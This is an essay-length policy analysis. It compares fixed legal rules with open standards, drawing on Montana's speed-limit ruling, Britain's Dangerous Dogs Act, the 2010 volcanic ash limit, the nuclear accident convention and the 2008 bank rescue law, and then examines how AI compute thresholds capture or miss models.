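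The court voted four to three to strike down the part of the law that made driving at an unreasonable speed a crime. It found that an average driver could not know what speed was illegal and that the law left a basic question of policy to individual officers and juries. Finding a safe speed required calculating how far the driver could see and how quickly the car could stop. The majority observed that highway engineers normally do this once and post a sign, which is close to Kaplow's case for rules. The majority inferred the danger of uneven enforcement from the lack of guidelines, without measuring how unevenly officers enforced the law.

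The dissenters had reasonable points. Chief Justice Turnage wrote that drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years, although for about half of that time federal limits meant they didn't have to work out a maximum themselves. Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, thought that 85 was plainly too fast on a road with steep hills where ranchers might be hauling hay. If so, Stanko could not complain that the law was unclear to others. But the seven judges disagreed about whether the speed was clearly illegal even though they had the same record of the eight-mile drive, which supports the majority's view that the law was vague.

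After the ruling, Montana could still prosecute vague traffic offenses such as reckless or careless driving. Flathead Beacon's *The Legendary Montanabahn* (2015) reports that the court upheld Stanko's convictions for driving at 117 and 121 mph. But a week after the ruling, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) applied it to another driver, holding that Leuchtman could not be convicted on speed alone under the same provision.

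Courts could strike down other vague laws for the same reason, including any AI law that made it a crime to create an "unreasonable risk", though the case is not binding precedent for those laws. A company's lawyers can study a vague duty for months, while Stanko had to choose a speed at the wheel, so a court might expect more of the company. Lawmakers can also make it less likely that a court will strike down a standard by using civil penalties. If a court does strike one down, the public loses that protection until legislators replace it.

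### The return of a number

Montana's legislature had rejected a speed limit bill in 1997. After the ruling, the attorney general asked for numerical limits, and by early February 1999 the state senate had passed a bill setting 75 mph on interstates. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Montana House Considers Speed Limit* (1999) described the legislation as on the fast track and noted that truckers took the opportunity to lobby for uniform limits. By May the interstate limit was 75, day and night. The legislators were in a hurry, but they had decades of experience with speed limits, including Montana's own night limits. Lawmakers choosing a number for a new technology would have much less experience to draw on.

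Arguments about this episode often cite the crash figures. Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reports 265 deaths in 1997, the most since the early 1980s, and says that the rise increased support for fixed limits. But Flathead Beacon describes deaths over the whole period, apart from that year, as mostly in line with historical trends. If each death were independent, chance alone would typically move an annual count of 265 by about 16 in either direction (the square root of 265). The actual variation would be larger because some crashes kill several people.

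A more basic problem is that Montana replaced a number with a standard and let people drive faster at the same time. An increase in deaths might have come from the higher speeds rather than the vagueness. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a state that replaced a 65 mph limit with a standard that everyone took to mean about 65. The head of Montana's traffic safety bureau told Deseret News that the state also attracted visitors who wanted to see how fast their cars could go. Comparing daytime car crashes with those at night, when the numerical limits still applied, would be more informative than the annual total, but it would not separate the effect of vagueness from that of higher speeds.

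### Companies with lawyers and legislators with deadlines

Frontier AI developers resemble the finance executives more than the drivers. A developer can plan a training run to stay below a compute threshold, much as an accountant can arrange a lease to last 74 percent of an asset's life. It also has time to take legal advice, which might restrain a self-serving reading of a vague duty or supply a more convincing one. The accounting experiments do not show which is more likely, because the participants decided alone. The participants also worked in a profession with established auditors, while a new AI regulator may not have enough people who understand a developer's systems to challenge the developer's account of them.

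The small number of AI developers could matter too. In the traffic-light experiment, one visible rule-breaker reduced compliance as much as the ambiguous light did. If one of five AI companies openly interpreted its duties loosely, the others might follow, particularly if they feared losing business to it. But a regulator can watch five companies much more closely than Montana's 190 officers could watch every driver. Nobody in these experiments risked causing a disaster, so we can learn little from them about how cautious people are when a mistake could be catastrophic.

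None of these studies put lawmakers under a deadline. The experimenters chose the wording in advance and measured how other people responded to it, so the studies cannot show how much haste raises a rule's error cost, which decided the earlier comparison. Researchers could find out by adapting Diver's idea of asking people to apply a law to hypothetical cases. They could give some legislative drafters a day and others a month to write a law for the same purpose, as a rule or as a standard, and then count how often people applying each draft reached the result its drafters wanted.

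## What happened to four emergency measures

Lawmakers in real emergencies face deadlines that the experiments lacked, and four measures give some idea of what happens afterward. Two used fixed lines: a British Act of 1991 that banned listed types of dog, and a limit on volcanic ash that let aircraft fly again over Europe in April 2010. The other two, a 1986 treaty on reporting nuclear accidents and the American bank rescue law of October 2008, used open terms.

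### What haste does to scrutiny

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) examined how Britain's Parliament handles bills that the government wants passed unusually quickly, and listed more than 30 of them. The committee set out five principles for such bills: Parliament should still scrutinize them effectively, their technical quality should not suffer, people affected should have a chance to influence them, each bill should be a proportionate response that respects constitutional rights, and the process should stay transparent.

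Witnesses described how haste undermines each of these. The Clerk of the House of Commons, its senior official, said that in the most extreme cases outsiders' ability to comment is "in practice non-existent", and that the risk of error grows with speed. Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, called the temptation to add unrelated measures to an urgent bill "nearly irresistible". In 1998, for example, Parliament passed an anti-terrorism law in two days after a bombing in Northern Ireland, and the government also used it to enact long-held plans on conspiracies to commit crimes abroad.

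Hurried laws also tend to last and to be used for new purposes. Parliament passed "temporary" terrorism powers in 1974, renewed them year after year, and moved many of them into a permanent Act in 2000. In 2008 the government froze the assets of an Icelandic bank, Landsbanki, under a law that Parliament had passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The committee found less evidence that haste produces laws that don't work. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called rushed legislation "invariably bad", but apart from the dogs Act its witness could not name a fast-tracked law that had proved redundant or unworkable. A provision of the 1998 law may also have been redundant. It let courts convict people of belonging to a banned organization partly on a senior police officer's opinion, and chief prosecutors knew of no case that had relied on it. But a former head of the Northern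 Ireland Office pointed out that laws also turn out faulty after Parliament has examined them exhaustively. Nobody gave the committee a comparison of how often rushed and unrushed laws fail.

The committee recommended that ministers explain why each part of a fast-tracked bill is urgent, whom they have consulted and whether existing law would be enough. It also wanted a review within two years and a presumption in favor of a sunset clause. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) goes further and calls it inappropriate to fast-track changes meant to be permanent. Governments do not always comply. During the 2025 debate on an emergency steel bill, Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained that the government had left two of the committee's questions unanswered, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes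 debates.

New Zealand's experience suggests that lawmakers can restrain a broad emergency power by listing the Acts it covers. After the Canterbury earthquakes, parliament let ministers override other Acts by order. *Some Notes on Emergency Legislation*, from Administrative Law Matters, quotes a parliamentary review which found that ministers had not abused this power, though it was broader than they needed. The review suggested that future emergency laws name the Acts ministers may override, and that legislators write the list after the disaster, when they know what the recovery requires.

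### Britain's list of dangerous dogs

On May 8, 1991, two pit bull terriers attacked Frank Tempest and severely injured his face. Ten days later another pit bull very seriously injured six-year-old Rucksana Khan. The Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, promised a ban on May 22, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of debates. The Commons took the bill through all its stages in one sitting on June 10, under a timetable that allowed debate until four in the morning. The House of Lords took the usual time, and the bill became law on July 25, 78 days after the first attack.

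The government had partly created the deadline itself. It had consulted on dog control a year earlier, and the opposition had proposed its own measures in March 1990. Baker told the Constitution Committee that if he had missed the deadline of the summer recess, a law would have taken nearly another year. He also asked what people would have said to him if a pit bull had killed a child in July.

The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* applied to "any dog of the type known as the pit bull terrier", to the Japanese tosa, and to any other type that the Home Secretary designated as bred for fighting. Baker designated two more, the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro, on the day the bill became law. Owners could keep a dog of a listed type only if they had it neutered, insured it and obtained a certificate of exemption.

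This is less of a bright line than it looks, because the pit bull is not a recognized breed in Britain and there was no pedigree to check. Baker admitted in the June debate, also in Hansard, that crossbreeding made the type hard to define. He still thought the phrase was "understandable to the lawyer and the layman", and he expected experts to find a more scientific definition in time. Meanwhile the Act made the owner prove that a dog was not a pit bull, so the owner would lose a doubtful case, but it did not specify which dogs were doubtful.

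The courts had to define "type", and in 1993 the High Court held that it was wider than "breed", according to LCCSA's *R on the application of Dunne v Knightsbridge Crown Court* (1993), a summary from a London solicitors' association. Judges could consult an American breeders' description of the pit bull and consider how the dog behaved. A dog was banned if it had most, or a substantial number, of a pit bull's characteristics. The list was therefore partly a standard by Kaplow's timing test, because owners learned much of its content two years after Parliament enacted it.

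The list left out most of the dogs that were hurting people. During questions on Baker's statement, an MP said that pit bulls had carried out 111 of the 465 serious attacks in London in the past year, or 24 percent. The next day, according to Hansard, another MP said that an alsatian had killed its owner in February 1991 and that in May two rottweilers had mauled a five-year-old, who needed 80 stitches. Baker excluded rottweilers because they were not bred to fight, in effect using the purpose of breeding as a proxy for danger. The Act dealt with other dogs through a standard, making it an offense to let any dog be "dangerously out of control" in public.

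The ban also covered dogs that posed little danger. Battersea Dogs & Cats Home, an animal shelter, said more than 70 percent of the pit bull types in its care could have gone to new owners, according to the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018). The law required the shelter to have them put down.

At first, courts also had to order the destruction of any dog whose owner had broken the ban. An amending Act in 1997 let courts spare a dog they did not consider a danger to the public. Baker told the Constitution Committee that this had ruined his law by allowing owners to argue endlessly over what was a pit bull. But the High Court case on that question came four years before the amendment, so the wording was already causing disputes. The amendment probably gave owners more reason to go to court, because they could now win by showing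 that their own dog was safe.

By May 2018 the register of exempted dogs contained 3,514 pit bull types but only 13 Dogo Argentinos, three tosas and no Filas, the other three types on the list. The pit bull entry was also becoming outdated, much as a technical threshold does. The police told the Commons committee that breeding had diluted the old fighting lines, so officers often met "near types" just outside the ban.

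### The XL Bully and the missing bite data

In autumn 2023, after several deaths, the government added a large dog called the XL Bully to the list. Its order reused the 1991 wording "known as" and left the height and other identifying features to official guidance. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Seventh Report of Session 2023–24* (2024) found the order defectively drafted in two respects. The order did not specify which dogs it covered, although owning one could be a crime, and it set the starting date by amending an earlier order that ministers had revoked in 2015. The department replied that it had wanted to stay consistent with the 1993 judgment. The department had 32 years of experience with this wording and still made a basic error, so haste in 1991 cannot explain all the Act's problems.

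Clear cases may have been easy to identify. In Parallel Parliament's *Legislation on Dangerous Dogs* (2023), an MP recalled that when a committee visited Battersea, staff identified a litter of puppies as XL Bullies without hesitation. He also estimated, in what he called a "back-of-a-cigarette-packet calculation", that these dogs might be 200 or 300 times more dangerous than others.

Any such figure depends on how many XL Bullies there were. Officials first estimated 10,000, but owners registered more than 50,000, according to *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act*, a 2025 report by the Animal Sentience Committee, which advises the government on animal welfare. If the MP relied on the official estimate, the corrected ratio would be 40 to 60. That is still high, but the low estimate also meant that the ban affected five times as many dogs as officials had expected. In early 2025 the police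 predicted that kennels and vets' bills alone would cost them over £25 million that financial year.

Dog attacks have become more common since Parliament passed the Act. Hospital admissions for attacks rose from 4,110 in 2005 to 7,461 in 2017. The BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* gives almost 11,000 for England in 2023–24. Police recorded 31,398 offenses in 2023 and 32,568 in 2024, the year the XL Bully ban took full effect, according to Countryfile's *Two years on*. Attacks that caused injury rose from 16,040 in 2020 to 29,400 in 2025, according to The Independent's *UK dog attack injuries continue to rise despite XL bully ban* (2026).

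These totals cover all dogs, and the official figures do not separate the banned types, so they do not prove that the ban failed, though critics often cite them as proof. A government official told the Commons committee that nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the ban. At another hearing, recorded by UK Parliament, one witness agreed that bites and deaths from banned types had fallen while attacks in general rose. Evidence from the Metropolitan Police can support either side. Legal breeds accounted for about 80 percent of its cases of dogs dangerously out of control in 2015–16. The banned types accounted for the rest, which is probably far more than their share of London's dogs and suggests that they were more dangerous. But even a perfect ban on them would not have prevented the cases involving legal breeds.

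The Animal Sentience Committee concluded that Britain has no reliable bite rates for different breeds, because nobody has to report a bite. The government therefore cannot tell, 35 years after it first banned certain types of dog, whether it chose the right ones. The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 (Amendment) Bill* (2025), a private member's bill introduced in the UK Parliament in March 2025, would require ministers to consult the public and publish comparative figures on deaths before banning another type.

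The rest of the scheme has changed just as slowly. During the Commons debate in 1991, two MPs warned that insurers were turning away owners of pit bulls. The insurance requirement lasted until June 30, 2026, according to the veterinary charity PDSA (2026).

### A number for volcanic ash

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash toward Europe on April 14, 2010. International guidance told pilots to avoid ash of any concentration. Regulators had good reason to fear ash, which had stopped all four engines on one passenger jet in 1982 and another in 1989, although both crews restarted them and landed. Pilots can easily fly around a plume over an empty ocean, but in 2010 the forecast cloud covered much of northern Europe, and airlines canceled about 100,000 flights in eight days.

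Requiring aircraft to avoid all ash is a clear bright-line rule, but it treats a faint haze like a dense plume. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority replaced the rule on April 20, six days after the eruption. Aircraft could then fly where the forecast ash concentration was below 2 milligrams per cubic meter, with extra precautions such as engine inspections above 0.2 milligrams. European transport ministers had agreed the day before to divide the sky into zones by risk.

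The authority could find a number so quickly because other organizations already had most of the information. Engine manufacturers knew how their engines coped with dust and sand, and had examined engines damaged by ash. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, had a computer model that could forecast both the ash cloud's position and its concentrations. KLM, Lufthansa and British Airways flew aircraft without passengers that weekend and inspected them afterward. The authority had to bring these groups together and get the manufacturers to accept a number.

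Before the crisis, manufacturers had little reason to name a safe level of ash. A company that did so could expect to be blamed for any accident at a lower level, and airspace closures had rarely cost its customers much. Once Europe's fleets were grounded, staying silent became expensive too. Kotowski and colleagues modeled this problem of private information, and in this case companies seem to have shared what they knew because of the emergency.

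Ash concentration is also a better proxy than a dog's ancestry, because ash itself damages engines. Its main weakness was the forecasting, which depended on how much ash the volcano was emitting, and observers could only estimate that. No airliner crashed after flights resumed, but a few weeks without an accident are not enough to show that 2 milligrams was the right limit. The first closure may also have been reasonable, since Icelandic and Danish scientists reported in 2011 that particles from the early eruption were hard and sharp enough to endanger aircraft.

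On May 18, four weeks after setting the limit, the authority allowed flights of limited duration in concentrations of up to 4 milligrams if the manufacturers agreed. By the time another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, British airlines could fly in denser ash if the authority accepted their evidence that it was safe. Airlines cancelled about 900 flights across Europe in three days. Grímsvötn's ash was coarser and fell sooner, so the new approach doesn't explain the whole difference.

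### A treaty without a threshold

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government did not publicly announce the accident until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Government experts met in Vienna that summer and drafted two treaties in under four weeks, one on reporting accidents and one on helping the victims. Governments adopted the first, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, on September 26, 153 days after the explosion. It came into force a month later.

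The convention requires a country to warn others "forthwith" of an accident that has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border, if the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It defines what the warning must contain much more exactly than when a warning is required. The country has to report the time, the place, the likely cause, the material released and the weather, among other details.

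The text contains no explanation for the lack of a figure, but setting one would have been difficult. The experts had little time and started from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. Governments also disagreed about what level of radiation was dangerous. That spring the West German federal authorities accepted up to 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine in a liter of milk (a becquerel is one atomic decay per second), while the German state of Hesse accepted only 20. Even an agreed figure for the size of a release would have been a rough measure of the danger to a neighboring country, which also depends on wind, rain and distance. And the convention has to work in the first hours after an accident, when a plant's operators may not have measured anything.

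An open term may therefore have been the best the drafters could do, but it lets the country with the most to hide judge whether its accident is significant. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. No government reported an accident. French nuclear safety experts placed the source between the Volga and the Urals, and in 2019 an international group of scientists traced it to the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied that an accident had happened there.

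The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even a government that admitted such a release could have argued that the convention didn't apply. A fixed threshold for the amount released would have removed that argument, but it wouldn't have forced a government to admit the release.

Governments can also use the latitude to be cautious. In June 2008 Slovenia alerted the rest of the European Union to a coolant leak at its Krško nuclear plant, although no radioactive material had escaped. It used a separate European system, set up in 1987, which requires a government to notify the others when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its people after a serious radiation accident. That trigger is easier to check than "significance", since a government can hardly tell its citizens to stay indoors without other countries noticing. The convention's wording has not changed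 in 40 years, but the atomic energy agency has made it more specific through guidance and a seven-level scale for rating accidents.

### Buying "troubled assets"

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. Within five days, the Treasury had sent Congress a three-page draft bill that would provide $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets from financial institutions. The House of Representatives rejected an expanded bill on September 29, and share prices plunged. Congress passed a revised version on October 3, 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day.

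The Treasury's draft would have covered only mortgages and investments based on them. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act also counted as a troubled asset "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the Treasury Secretary found necessary for financial stability. He first had to consult the chairman of the Federal Reserve and notify Congress in writing. The Act combined this open-ended term with fixed limits, including a cap on total purchases and the release of purchasing authority in installments.

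The Treasury soon relied on the broader wording. On October 14, 11 days after the signing, it announced that it would spend up to $250 billion on shares in banks, half of it in nine large ones. Mortgage investments were hard to price and slow to buy, while new capital strengthened a bank immediately. In November Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets directly. Under the original draft, he would probably have needed a second law to buy the shares, and Congress had nearly rejected the first.

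Officials then applied the same words more broadly than many legislators had expected. In December the Senate blocked a bill to rescue American carmakers, and a week later the Bush administration lent General Motors and Chrysler money from the bank fund. The Act authorized purchases from financial institutions, which it defined as "including, but not limited to" banks, insurers and similar firms. Indiana pension funds that had lent to Chrysler challenged this use of the money. A federal appeals court held that they had no right to bring the challenge, and the Supreme Court later set that decision aside because the case was moot. As with the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, officials were able to act as quickly as they wanted, but no one established the limits of their authority.

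Congress also wanted the money to keep people in their homes, but the Treasury's program to reduce mortgage payments helped far fewer households than the government had forecast. In 2010 Congress cut the $700 billion to $475 billion and barred new programs. Most recipients repaid the money, so the Congressional Budget Office eventually put the net cost at about $31 billion. That is much less than people feared in 2008, partly because of the law's wording but also because the banks recovered.

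### What four chosen cases can show

| Measure | Days from trigger to adoption | First major change | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dogs list | 78 | Almost six years later | Parliament |
| Ash limit | 6 | 28 days later | The aviation regulator |
| Nuclear accident convention | 153 | None to the wording | The member governments |
| Bank rescue law | 18 | 11 days later (new use, same text) | The Treasury Secretary |

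How quickly these four measures were corrected depended less on whether they were rules or standards than on who could correct them. A regulator doubled the numerical ash limit for some flights within a month, while the text of the convention, which is a standard, has not changed since 1986. A numerical limit set in a hurry need not last if someone other than the legislature can change it.

The power to revise a law can also be uneven, as it was under the dogs Act. Ministers could add a type of dog by signing an order, but only Parliament could let a court spare a harmless dog. This reversed Schauer's pattern, in which exceptions come more easily than extensions, and meant that a list that was already too broad could be extended more quickly than it could be relaxed.

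The ash case also suggests when a numerical limit set in a hurry might work. Regulators measured the ash that caused the damage, and engine makers already had data on how much was too much. The drafters of the dogs Act had neither advantage. Developers measure compute accurately, but a legislature choosing a compute threshold would have no comparable data on what level is dangerous.

These four cases can't show how often hurried rules or standards fail, because all four are famous, and laws usually become famous by causing trouble or controversy. The dogs Act is the first example that critics of hasty legislation cite, while a dull emergency law that worked would probably not appear in a comparison like this. A fairer test would start with the Constitution Committee's full list of fast-tracked bills, classify each main provision as a rule or a standard before looking at its history, and count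 how many Parliament or the courts had to repair.

The cases also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of choosing a rule over a standard. No police force enforces a treaty among governments, and a regulator set the ash limit without a new law. Even the division into two rules and two standards is rough, because the list of dogs depended on a vague word and the most open-ended of the four measures included a spending limit in dollars.

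## What AI compute thresholds have caught and missed

Governments setting compute thresholds for AI in 2023 had no data comparable to the engine makers' data on volcanic ash. The United States and the European Union chose their thresholds within six weeks of each other, and the two differed by a factor of ten.

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The order also described the targeted models in words, as ones that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls the numerical and verbal definitions complementary. The 10²⁶ threshold was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Models trained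 mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for legal definitions that use compute thresholds (*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Center for Data Innovation, August 2026). She points out that no model on the market had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his executive order on AI.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The first model known to have crossed the threshold, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out the following month. During the almost 15 months it was in force, the American threshold covered no released model that outsiders could identify. But developers had to report during training, so the government may have heard about some models earlier.

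The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, without a compute threshold. Negotiators added one late in 2023 and settled the Act in three days of talks that December. The Commission explained that the threshold, 10²⁵ operations, would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. That fits estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for the largest first-generation Gemini. The negotiators seem to have started from the models they wanted to cover and set the threshold just below them. This is a quick way to get a usable number, but it selects the largest models of 2023, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

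California's legislators had more time. Their first attempt, SB 1047, set a threshold that combined 10²⁶ operations with $100 million in training costs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics warned that a threshold nobody could update might eventually catch routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener used their recommendations to expand a second bill, SB 53 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). It became law in September 2025 and kept the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

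Legislators changed the revenue test much more readily. In July 2025, California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added an annual revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups. By the time Newsom signed the law, its strictest duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally had a $100 million floor on compute costs. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Maldonado reports that legislators replaced both provisions with California's language in March 2026, and that Illinois's SB 315 matches that language.

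| Measure | Training compute | Company test | What crossing the line leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | 10²⁶ | None | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | A presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | A published safety framework and incident reports |
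| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar duties and a yearly outside audit |

None of these thresholds was set within days or weeks of a disaster, as Britain's list of dogs was. The European one came closest to hurried lawmaking, because negotiators settled it at the end, under pressure to finish. California's law took two attempts and an expert inquiry, but the state still kept the stopgap threshold from an order that was no longer in force. Posner expected legislatures to imitate earlier statutes instead of calculating, and they seem to have done so. Copying may have been sensible, since nobody had an obviously better figure and developers would rather deal with one threshold than several. But because of the copying, the agreement of three states on 10²⁶ is not independent evidence that the number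 is right.

The consequences of crossing the threshold have also grown. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes the Illinois audits as the first mandatory annual third-party audits. Wrongly covering a harmless model therefore burdens its developer more in Illinois than it did under Biden's order, which required only a report.

### Thirty-three models from twelve developers

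Outsiders have to estimate how many models are over either line, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases, high scorers on public leaderboards and popular downloads. If a company had disclosed a model's size and the amount of training data, or the chips and time it used, Epoch calculated the compute from those. For other language models, it usually estimated compute by comparing their test scores with those of models whose compute it knew.

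Epoch's list contains 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They come from 12 developers, which may explain why reports in the spring of 2026 gave totals as far apart as 12 and more than 30. Some may have counted developers instead of models. The newest entries date from the middle of 2025, and developers have probably trained many more models above the threshold since, so 33 is a minimum. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, though it can't rule out that they exceed it.

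Most of the figures are rough, and Epoch rates only nine as high-precision. It gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it lists because of their performance and their makers' resources. When Epoch tried the test-score method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It used that method for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and got 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the model could easily have been below the European threshold. A developer with good records may be able to apply the threshold exactly, but a regulator without those records would have trouble enforcing it.

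Some of the models on the list don't fit the popular idea of a dangerous AI. One comes from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10²⁵, and three others generate video. Some of these may have no duties under European law, which covers only general-purpose models on the European market, but compute alone does not separate them from the rest. Epoch found no biology model of this size, so a specialized model that could help someone design a pathogen would probably fall well under the threshold. Biden's order had addressed that gap with a separate limit of 10²³, which California did not copy.

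The American threshold caught surprisingly few models at first. Only two on the list are above 10²⁶: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch thinks the true figure for Claude Opus 4 could be as low as half the threshold. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is estimated at 6.4 × 10²⁵, but an error of average size would put it over the threshold, so the estimate doesn't prove it was exempt. Still, in mid-2025 the public evidence did not place any OpenAI or Google model clearly above a threshold that legislators intended for the most advanced developers.

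Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above the American line of 10²⁶ by the start of 2026, about 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. A notable model is one that is state of the art, highly cited or otherwise important. The 2030 projection falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organization GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European line by the end of 2028.

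Epoch's projections count a model and the variants built on it as one. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it, count once. If a law required a separate report for each variant, there would be more reports than Epoch projects. Epoch concludes that governments with a fixed threshold will have to enlarge their regulators or raise the threshold.

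### How ordinary models rise past a fixed line

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose another developer uses a hundredth of that, or 5 × 10²⁴. If its training runs and the leaders' both grow fivefold a year, it will cross the European threshold after about five months and the American one after about 22 months, while remaining just as far behind the leaders in relative terms.

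Epoch's median projection shows the same effect across the industry. In 2030, only 11 new models would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the frontier in 2025, would be average for a notable model.

All this assumes that developers keep increasing the size of their training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-4.5's disappointing reception strengthened doubts about whether ever larger runs were worth the money, though it argues that the race isn't over. A slowdown would leave fewer models above 10²⁶ than Epoch projects, but not necessarily fewer capable ones, because developers have other ways to improve a model.

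### How capable models stay under it

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C = C₀ / rᵗ

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start. Epoch reports that existing estimates of r run from 1.8 to 5.3. The middle of that range on a multiplicative scale is about 3 (√(1.8 × 5.3) ≈ 3.1).

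An older forecast gives a rough check. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. Some of that comes from cheaper hardware. Epoch expects computing power per dollar to grow 1.3-fold a year, and dividing four by 1.3 leaves, again, about threefold a year from other sources.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10²⁵ after one year | 10²⁵ after two years | 10²⁵ after three years | 10²⁶ after three years |
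|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²² | 6.7 × 10²³ |

At the middle rate, a developer in December 2026, three years after the European negotiations, could match a model that was exactly on the European line in 2023 with about a twenty-seventh of the compute. Even at the slowest rate, it would need less than a fifth. After three years, the slowest and fastest rates give compute requirements that differ 25-fold, so a legislature that wanted its law to account for this drift would have trouble choosing a schedule.

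Distillation is a faster route, because the small model gets much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado lists other techniques with a similar result, such as pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a finished model. New York dropped its provision on distilled models, so none of the three state laws has a separate test for them.

Developers can also shift computation from training to use. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the computation this takes doesn't count toward a training threshold. Epoch judges that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below even the European threshold. Caputo (2025) points out that thresholds like the European one are based on the assumption that gains in ability come mainly from more compute and data. That was largely true while developers improved models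 by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

### Whether the line should go up or down

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that "frontier AI" can mean either the models at or beyond the current cutting edge or any model above a certain level of risk. Legislators who want to regulate the cutting edge should raise the threshold as budgets and the largest training runs grow, while those concerned with a level of risk should lower it as better efficiency reduces the compute needed to reach that level.

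After three years of fivefold annual growth, the largest training run uses 125 times as much compute, so a model trained with exactly the amount set by a fixed threshold has fallen far behind the leaders. If efficiency has improved threefold a year, that model also has abilities that would have taken 27 times as much compute three years earlier.

Projections that hundreds of models will be covered don't by themselves prove that the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations will be over-inclusive. If a model trained with that much compute was risky enough to regulate in 2025, one trained in 2030 with the same compute and better methods will probably be at least as capable. Maldonado expects the law to impose audits and reports on developers whose models "pose nothing resembling catastrophic risk". That would be true only if the threshold was too low from the start, or if people had learned by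 then to manage such models safely.

Experience with the lower line gives her some support. GPT-4, one of the models that Europe chose 10²⁵ to catch, has been in public use since March 2023 without causing a catastrophe. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a draft federal bill that used the lower line and asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier. If "frontier" means the cutting edge, it clearly isn't, since the largest known training run used 50 times as much compute.

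Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient would be hard. Epoch counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. A European threshold of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would probably cover hundreds of models by now, many of them from universities and small companies. Legislators chose compute as the measure partly to avoid regulating those developers.

### What counts as training

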